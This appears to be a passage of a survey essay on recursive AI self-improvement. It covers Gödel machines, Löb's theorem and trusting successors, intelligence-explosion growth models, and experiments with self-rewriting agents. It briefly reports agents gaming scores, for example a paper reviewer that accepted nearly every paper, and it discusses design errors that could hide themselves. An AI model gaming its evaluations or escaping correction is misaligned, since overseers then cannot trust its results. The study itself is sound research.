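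5. The rewrite can replace all the software, including the proof searcher. Only a few things that the hardware controls, such as the clock, are out of its reach.

Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns a point every ten steps, so its expected total is 100,000 points. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps to install and then double the machine's rate of earning, for a total of 199,800. Before switching, the machine has to prove that switching now is better than carrying on as it is. Proving that 199,800 is more than 100,000 isn't enough, because the machine might soon find an even better rewrite if it carries on, and the proof has to include that chance.

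This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If the utility function can be written in the machine's formal language and the axioms are consistent, then every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce. So the machine won't take a small gain that rules out a larger one. But the theorem also seems to need the axioms to be true. If they misdescribe a robot's motor, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

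The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Some useful changes can't be proved useful, and the machine has to ignore those even with unlimited computing power. Others have proofs that the machine won't find in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The searcher gives each program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need roughly 3,200 years to give that program a single step. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile.

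Engineers constantly improve software and neural networks by trying a change and measuring what happens, and they rarely prove anything. This makes it hard to accept Schmidhuber's reason for not being troubled by the unprovable improvements, which is that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". Later programs named after the Gödel machine also use tests instead of proofs.

Proof may be more practical for the narrower purpose of preserving chosen properties of a system. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes letting a system modify itself only when the modification comes with a proof that those properties will survive. Proving that a new version never deletes a user's files should be far easier than proving that it is a better researcher.

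### No general test for improvement

No procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it is better than the present one. Suppose such a procedure existed. Given any program P and a program B that is better than the present one, we could write a candidate that runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like B. If P never finishes, the candidate never does anything useful. The candidate is therefore an improvement exactly when P finishes, so we could use the procedure to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

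Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the set of programs whose performance reaches some chosen level.

The judge's task is the same whether a machine will overwrite itself with the candidate program or start it on another computer, so the theorem limits building a successor just as much as self-editing.

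This result rules out a method that correctly judges every program, however long the program runs, but many particular comparisons are still easy. Schmidhuber points out that a real machine deals with only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long. A company that compares two models on 10,000 programming tasks does much the same, and risks missing a fault that would appear on a task outside the test.

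The practical difficulties are probably worse than the theoretical one. Yampolskiy asks how a system should choose between a version better at chess and one better at poker, or how it could test for intelligence above its own. He also expects that small errors missed by every test will build up over the generations. A machine that trains successors has all these problems too.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

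A machine that requires proof has the further difficulty that a consistent formal system can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it can build a more capable successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, because it can't predict the successor's actions well enough to check them one by one. But the successor's proofs are in the machine's own logic, so by Löb's theorem the machine can't prove this unless it can already prove that every action is safe. It could build a successor with a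 weaker logic, but that successor would then have to give its own successor a weaker logic still.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same difficulty for an agent that activates a second agent and for a machine that wants to modify its own source code. The self-modifying machine can't even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, likewise sees "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. People trust their later selves in this way all the time. For example, a driver plans a route through a strange city and leaves the details to be decided at the wheel a few hours later.

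Too much trust causes a different failure. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that an agent carelessly designed to trust its future versions can put off an important task forever. For example, a machine might need to press a button once, on any day. If it concludes each morning that tomorrow's version will press the button, it never does so.

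Logicians have found several partial ways around Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions endless chains of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) programmed a limited form of self-trust into a theorem prover by assuming that a certain kind of very large infinite set exists. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent because of the theorem, and offers two that don't. Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their properties as they change.

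Christiano doubts that the obstacle matters much. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that an AI should judge a proposed system from evidence, as it judges anything else, whether that system is a new AI or a later version of itself. People need no axiom to trust themselves; they do so because they have usually turned out to be reliable. An older system could watch a newer one at work before handing over control. This would not have to happen millions of times, since ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold.

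His argument assumes an AI that already shares our values and judges evidence as well as we do, and he admits that the most worrying design errors are those that would prevent their own detection. But he is right that Löb's theorem limits only machines that require certainty, which the people now building AI systems have never had about the next one.

### What a closed program can gain

Other results concern information. The algorithmic complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the full list.

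Matt Mahoney, whose proof Yampolskiy summarises, considered an endless series of programs in which each outputs the next, which is better at some goal. If the programs receive no outside input, the first determines all the others. The first program and the number n are then enough to specify the program at generation n. The later program's complexity can therefore exceed the first one's by only about as many binary digits as it takes to write n, plus a constant. Writing n takes 20 digits after a million generations and 30 after a billion.

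Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge. That is fair if "knowledge" means facts about the world that its starting information doesn't imply. A sealed program can't learn the melting point of a new alloy by rewriting itself. But a program can become much more useful without becoming much more complex. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A table of the best moves would be enormously more useful, yet it adds almost no information in Mahoney's sense, because the short program could eventually compute it.

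Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't distinguish what a program can do now from what it could learn to do, and the same reasoning would imply that no student could learn calculus.

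Mahoney's bound applies directly to successors, since each program in his series outputs the next. But it applies only while the series receives no outside input, and real AI projects take in new text, experimental results and user reactions. A system that learns almost entirely from its own output can get worse. Zhang and colleagues discuss "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. A machine needs outside data to keep improving, as Benthall also concluded.

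### Does the system have to examine itself?

Most of these results set limits on any process of improvement, but in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued for a requirement on the system itself. They call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, and define it as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and aim changes accordingly.

Their formal model is a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program, which runs next. The theorem behind their claim assumes that the system:

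- is finite;
- is self-contained, so that nobody outside supplies it with its own code;
- works out each change itself, though it may receive rewards from outside;
- can write anything into any part of its code, and can still do so afterwards.

The proof uses the case where a system that can rewrite its own source code makes no change. The system must then output its complete source code unaltered. It can't store an exact copy of that code, because any part of a finite text is shorter than the whole. So it must contain a description of its working parts and a mechanism for expanding that description, as a quine does.

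This proves less than the word "introspection" suggests, because a program can contain a full description of itself without understanding it, as a quine does. The last assumption is also much stronger than improvement requires, since a program that could never change one small routine might still improve everything else. Zhang and colleagues also make the broader claim that only a system with the full introspective design can sustain recursive self-modification, but they present it as a conjecture.

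In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the related claim that truly self-improving agents must be able to evaluate and adapt how they learn. This requires good judgement about learning methods, which an agent could have without seeing its source code.

Zhang and colleagues find that today's language models can introspect only in limited ways. In one experiment they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. In another, models predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than a different model with similar knowledge did. They add that a model has no established access to its own weights, and that because weights are numerical, a model could describe itself only approximately and the errors would build up. The claim that a model could describe itself only approximately seems mistaken for models on ordinary computers, because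 a weights file is a finite string of digits that a computer can copy exactly.

The requirement applies to whichever unit is supposed to improve. Zhang and colleagues consider a language model alone and an agent made of a model and its scaffold. An agent that rewrites its scaffold but not its model fails the requirement because it changes only part of itself. They don't consider a laboratory, the unit that produces better models.

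Suppose the unit is all the software in a fully automated laboratory: the training code, the data, the weights of every model, and the programs that run experiments and install new versions. The laboratory keeps a complete archive of its working software and a script that can restore everything from the archive. The archive doesn't have to contain itself, because the script can copy it, just as von Neumann's copier duplicates the blueprint. The laboratory can therefore produce its own complete code without getting it from outside. If its models also choose and install the changes, it meets the assumptions about self-containment and working out its own changes. It can rewrite any file it holds, and before installing a new version it can run a trial copy and measure the results, which is a limited kind of self-simulation.

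No model in this laboratory has to read its own weights, just as none has to in Drexler's automated services. If we draw the boundary around a single model instead, the laboratory is supplying its code from outside, and Zhang and colleagues would say that the model isn't improving autonomously.

A laboratory with human researchers fails Zhang and colleagues' condition if the researchers count as part of the unit, because nobody has a description of their brains, let alone the ability to rewrite them. If the researchers don't count, the software fails the condition, because people outside it choose many of the changes. Yet laboratories like this have produced a long series of more capable models. Zhang and colleagues can reply that their condition applies only to improvement without human help, and it may well be right in that case. But an intelligence explosion could happen with people still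 approving each new version.

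## Growth models of the feedback loop

The theorems about self-changing programs limit what improvement can achieve, but they don't show how fast it would happen. Economists have equations for the speed of technological progress, and several groups have recently applied them to AI research. The main unknown in these models is how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. The models have no variable for whether a system edits itself or builds another one.

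### The core equation

Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, usually its efficiency. If A doubles, the same work takes half the computing power.
- Ȧ ("A dot") is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research effort into progress. It has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ.
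- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. This is Thorstad's worry about research, expressed as a number.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Historical estimates fit this pattern and, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), suggest that progress in AI algorithms can't sustain its own acceleration without another feedback loop.

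AI researchers could supply that loop. Let C be the computing power that runs them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is constant and Ȧ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). When the exponent is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. When it is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β, the percentage keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a fixed date (a finite-time singularity).

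L covers any kind of research labour. A thousand copies of a model could spend a year designing a successor, or one very fast program could spend the year rewriting itself. If they put in the same effort and raised A by the same amount, both would enter the equation in the same way. Self-editing could still change the values in the equation, for example by making research more productive.

### Two worked cases

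Suppose A starts at 1 and the constant is 1 per year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2, and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, where t is in years. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.8, and the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
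| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The three columns look similar after a year, so early measurements would barely distinguish them. Progress also continues when the exponent is below 1. In the first column, A rises 32-fold in five years and 243-fold in ten, although its growth rate halves over the first five years.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity such as efficiency to become infinite in this way. Something the model omits, such as a physical limit, must slow the growth before the date of the singularity. The equation could still describe much of the rise before then.

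### Different meanings of "r"

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) use r for the ratio λ/β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses φ (phi) for 1 − β and states the condition as φ + λ > 1.

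These conditions are all equivalent to λ > β, but the values of r differ except at the threshold or when β is 1. The exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5 in the worked case that diverges, compared with 0.8 and 0.67 in the case that slows down.

Suppose the ratio is 2 and a laboratory doubles its research labour. Progress speeds up, then slows as ideas become harder to find, but A will have quadrupled by the time the growth rate falls back to its old level. If AI does the research, quadrupling A also quadruples the labour, which is more than the original doubling. In the rest of this section, "returns" means this ratio.

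### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models by the number of published papers. Forethought, a research organisation, gives one of the other estimates for computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli (2026) gives the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also lists an earlier one for computer chess.

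| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Listed by Tadepalli | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mostly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1, so the data are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

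Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. They calculate that each doubling of A would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that nothing else slows it.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both limit λ to at most 1. The data may be too weak to estimate the two parameters separately, even if they provide some information about the ratio between them.

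The measures of effort are also weak. Measuring effort by papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research more fully would probably raise the estimated returns, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger training runs. If so, the returns with a fixed stock of chips would be lower.

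### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two effects of better software. Efficiency is how much research AI does with each unit of computing power, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If people still have to do some tasks, those become a bottleneck, however efficient AI is. If AI could do every task but no more efficiently than before, the same chips would have to cover more work.

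By Tadepalli's figures, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4. These rates give returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of software tasks that the best models can complete, which has recently doubled about every four months. After removing the growth due to more computing power, Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45.

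Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli combines four estimates, which range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. Used alone, the lowest would put the returns for efficiency at about 0.1, and the highest at about 1.4.

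### The dispute over computing power

Waiting for experiments could hold up even a very large number of AI researchers, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. The core equation omits this constraint, and so does Tadepalli's model, which uses computing power only to run the AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu use σ (sigma) to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better, and the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

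Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per researcher, which gave a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment of nearly full size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero. On that estimate, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

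The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They acknowledge that this means assuming the number of full-size experiments never changed.

More efficient software might ease the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* cites past algorithmic improvements that made experiments and training runs more efficient. If experiments stay the same size, doubling A gives a laboratory twice as many experiments as well as twice as many researchers. The condition is then λ > β again, whatever the value of σ. But if experiments have to grow with the latest models, the added efficiency doesn't help, because the same improvements also make those models effectively larger.

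Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, noting that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which σ is exactly 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of spending on AI research, so increasing labour alone has about a third of the effect of increasing both. Dividing the returns by three lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the other estimates also fall below 1.

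Even a severe compute shortage wouldn't necessarily keep progress slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit rules out a singularity, but a year's worth of today's progress would still take only about 12 days.

### Three feedback loops

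AI could also improve the supply of computing power. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and scaffolds. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories to make more chips.

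| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The chances apply to each loop by itself, after AI has taken over the work, and don't account for obstacles such as regulation. The last column gives estimates of how much each loop could multiply the effective computing power for AI before approaching physical limits.

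Of the three feedback loops, only the software loop could run on code changes alone, and it often works by training a new model instead. The other two don't require an AI to edit its own code.

Davidson and colleagues consider the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so the returns are already about 1. Better robot designs would raise the returns further, unless raw materials became much harder to obtain. With all three loops running, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent.

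An explosion could happen even if software research ran into diminishing returns. In one modeled scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, and then progress slows. More and better chips later restart the acceleration, slowly at first.

### Why generation time matters

The core equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. A company trains a model, uses it for research, and then trains the next one. In the worked case with an exponent of 1.2, A reached infinity after five years. If improvements take effect only once a year, A reaches 76 in that time. If they take effect every three months, it reaches about 2,400. Shorter steps give a larger number, but A stays finite as long as the steps have a fixed length.

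Ord proves a general version of this result. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth turn of the loop, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that this turn adds to A. There is a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite amount.

The first condition means that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it on every turn is fast enough, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes. If the turns instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains are.

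A singularity is different from fast growth. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This satisfies both conditions, but if the first turn takes a year, the singularity is about a century away, and A rises very slowly for most of that time. A loop that doubles A every three months never reaches a singularity, yet it multiplies A about a trillionfold in ten years, so an intelligence explosion could happen without a singularity.

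Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the loop from human speed to machine speed, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate until A approached some upper limit.

In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, A would be doubling in about 15 days by the ninth doubling. A large training run can currently take three months or more, and they list training time among the possible bottlenecks. To keep up that pace, either training would have to become much faster, or many of the gains would have to come without a new training run.

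### Where self-editing could save time

Self-modification could matter here because editing a scaffold is much faster than training a successor. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI developers could make and test some improvements to a trained model within a day. Ord suggests that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, by contrast, might take decades.

If a model with fixed weights repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold, however, Ord would expect some improvement but not a runaway process, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Such a loop might meet his first condition but fail the second. Training a new model takes longer but can change much more.

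The feedback loop could shorten without an AI that edits itself. A laboratory could use each model to make the next one faster to train, so the time between generations would fall even though each model stayed unchanged. It could also improve a copy of a trained model while the original kept working. With either approach, the time per generation would eventually reach a minimum.

Self-editing therefore helps most with gains made between training runs. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to use up the quickest improvements first, after which training time would limit software progress.

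### Measuring efficiency instead of intelligence

Most of these models describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which allows more copies, but don't directly describe it becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion". Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

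It isn't clear whether this leads the models to underestimate or overestimate the feedback. Ord suggests that they may give a lower limit, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring intelligence could lower the estimated returns. Tadepalli's model partly includes ability, but only up to tasks that people can do. If an AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency.

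Intelligence also has no natural scale. Suppose A is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its error rate falls to zero on some date, A becomes infinite on that date, although the share of correct answers has only reached 100 percent. Ord uses this example to show that a singularity in one measure needn't involve unlimited intelligence.

Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. If a laboratory suddenly had a vast number of AI researchers, the equation would predict almost unlimited progress at once. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time and that some discoveries have to come before others.

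*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shares two authors with a 2026 note for the AI evaluation group METR. The note lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. The two authors don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

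## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

The growth models have no variable for self-editing, but researchers can run an experiment with and without it. Since 2023, several groups have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and some have made this comparison. Each program consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a scaffold, which the program rewrites.

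### STOP and Gödel Agent

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short "improver" program. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on its own code. STOP scores each new improver by how well it improves solutions to a set of tasks. The prompt includes the improver's code and a description of the scoring, but not the tasks.

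The main task was to find a hidden rule in strings of bits when some of the example answers were wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, average results rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several candidates at once. One rewritten improver also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. On one kind of logic puzzle, it scored 75 percent, compared with 21 percent for the original.

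With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a weak system may be unable to start the process, though the experiment was very small. It also ran for too few rounds to show whether GPT-4's gains would have levelled off. Zelikman and colleagues say STOP isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that changes its own logic as it runs. The agent does this by "monkey patching", which means replacing parts of a program in memory without restarting it, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This changes the agent's code but not the weights of the model it calls. *Gödel Agent* warns that an agent may become too complex to understand itself, and so lose the ability to improve. This problem is also a weak point in the self-rewriting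 version of Chalmers's argument.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it can change its code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
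2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent. The parent itself stays in the archive unchanged.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents may attempt up to 200.
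5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is low.

The score therefore affects which agents become parents, but doesn't decide which ones the system keeps. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets a selection weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30 percent of its tasks and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

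The first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0 percent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

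The agents had made fairly ordinary engineering improvements. They could now view part of a file and replace a few lines, and they made several attempts at a problem and used a model to select the best one. They could change their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the benchmark, the rules of the archive or the procedure for deciding what to improve.

When o1 proposed improvements, it saw the benchmark's hidden tests, so answers could have leaked into an agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and the code changes and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised SWE-bench answers.

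### The same search without self-improvement

To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the search with the first agent doing all the editing. Agents in the archive could still be improved further, but they never used their new abilities to make the next agents. In another comparison, improved agents did the editing but there was no archive, so each round started from the latest working agent.

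| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any editing | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot column covers only the 50 or so tasks used during the search, so 28.0 percent should be compared with the full system's 38.0 percent on those tasks, not with its 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark.

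When the first agent did all the editing, the system achieved about three fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks, but its progress tapered off early. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. In the full SWE-bench run, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the first agent did all the editing, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making new agents.

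The size of the benefit is uncertain. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the run with the fixed editor about $10,000, so some of the full system's advantage may come from using more computing power. Chance could also move a score on 200 tasks by three or four points. The Polyglot result looks more reliable, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

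The archive of old versions mattered more than self-improvement. Without it, agents that edited themselves gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, much less than the fixed editor gained with an archive. If one bad edit can spoil every later version, a system that overwrites itself is worse off than one that can go back to its old versions.

This is the most direct experimental test of whether improvement depends on self-rewriting, but the difference between the two runs is whether a better agent gets to design the next one. The parent survives unchanged in both, so both could count as successor-building. The result is therefore modest evidence for something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, since better agents were better designers, but it doesn't show that they had to work on their own code. To test that, researchers could ask each improved agent to write a new kind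 of agent from scratch, without seeing its own code, and let the new agent design the next.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving agents. Getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't have the same effect. The procedure for choosing improvements was also fixed, and people had written it specifically for coding.

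In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent has access to the code, earlier agents and their results, and the number of rounds left. It can change prompts, tools, memory and the order of steps. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed.

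The agents worked on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking, but the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. The table gives the median of five runs, each lasting 100 rounds.

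| Run | Paper review | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any editing | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent does all the editing | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero make the benefit look larger than it is. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Another agent scored 49 percent by accepting nearly every paper, so much of the rise to 71 percent came from learning to answer in a usable form. The first meta agent was also a weak baseline, since its only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

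The hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a better comparison. Its improved agents did the editing, but they couldn't change the procedure that chose the improvements. The full hyperagent system scored higher than this version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ability to edit the procedure may therefore have done little more than replace some human engineering.

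The transfer experiment gives stronger evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent so it could improve the task agent but not itself. After 50 rounds, the median score had risen from 0 to 0.63. With the original meta agent, the median stayed at 0. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agent.

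The meta agents had learned to keep records. In one run, a version of the paper reviewer began accepting 94 percent of papers. The meta agent recorded that its last change had gone too far, then wrote stricter criteria. Record-keeping is useful for improving almost any program. The meta agents had learned it by editing themselves, but they used it on a different program while their own code stayed the same.

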